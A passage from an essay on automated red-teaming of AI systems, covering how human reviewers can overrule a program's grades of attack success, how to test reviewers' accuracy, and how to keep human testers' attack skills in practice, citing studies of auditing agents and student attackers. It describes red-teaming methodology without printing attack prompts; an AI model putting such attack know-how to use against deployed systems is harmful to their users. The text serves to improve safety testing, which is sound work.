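The programs also take up experts' time. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce. The practitioners wanted to know what an exercise had covered and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix. They also saw the auditing agents as systems that someone has to test and keep up to date.

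Teams can let reviewers overrule the program's grades but limit when they do so. Even skilled reviewers can do harm when exceptions are rare, as the broken-leg arithmetic shows, so a reviewer should have to name a fact that a colleague can check, such as a harmful passage hidden behind a refusal. Lowering a grade could require a second person's approval, since it may let a dangerous flaw through. The team should also keep the original grade. Park and colleagues' dashboard shows both verdicts when a person and the program disagree, and Dheekonda and colleagues let reviewers record why they reclassify a result.

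A team can use these records to test its reviewers. A panel could judge 100 outputs on which reviewers overruled the program, without knowing which verdict came from the program. If the reviewers were right in 60 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 50 to 70 per cent, so their changes might be little better than chance. The team could then stop allowing overrides and use the reviewers' ratings as one input to the grade.

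### Keeping testers in practice

Testers who mostly supervise a program may lose the skills they need when it stalls. There is little direct evidence on this, and *AutoAnalysis* cautions that its results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. The student study contains hints in both directions. One student said of the assisted session, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it", and six said the program's suggestions had limited their ideas. Yet the messages students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9 per cent) than in the unassisted one (4.4 per cent), perhaps because they had learned from the suggestions. Twelve minutes is too short to show how testers' skills would change over a year.

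One precaution is to have testers attack some new scenarios before they see any of the program's output. This gives them practice with quick feedback and keeps their list of failures separate from the program's, as capture-recapture requires. A large team could also test whether skills fade by randomly assigning some testers to extra unaided work. After six months, all the testers would attack the same unfamiliar scenarios without help, and the team could compare how many each group broke.
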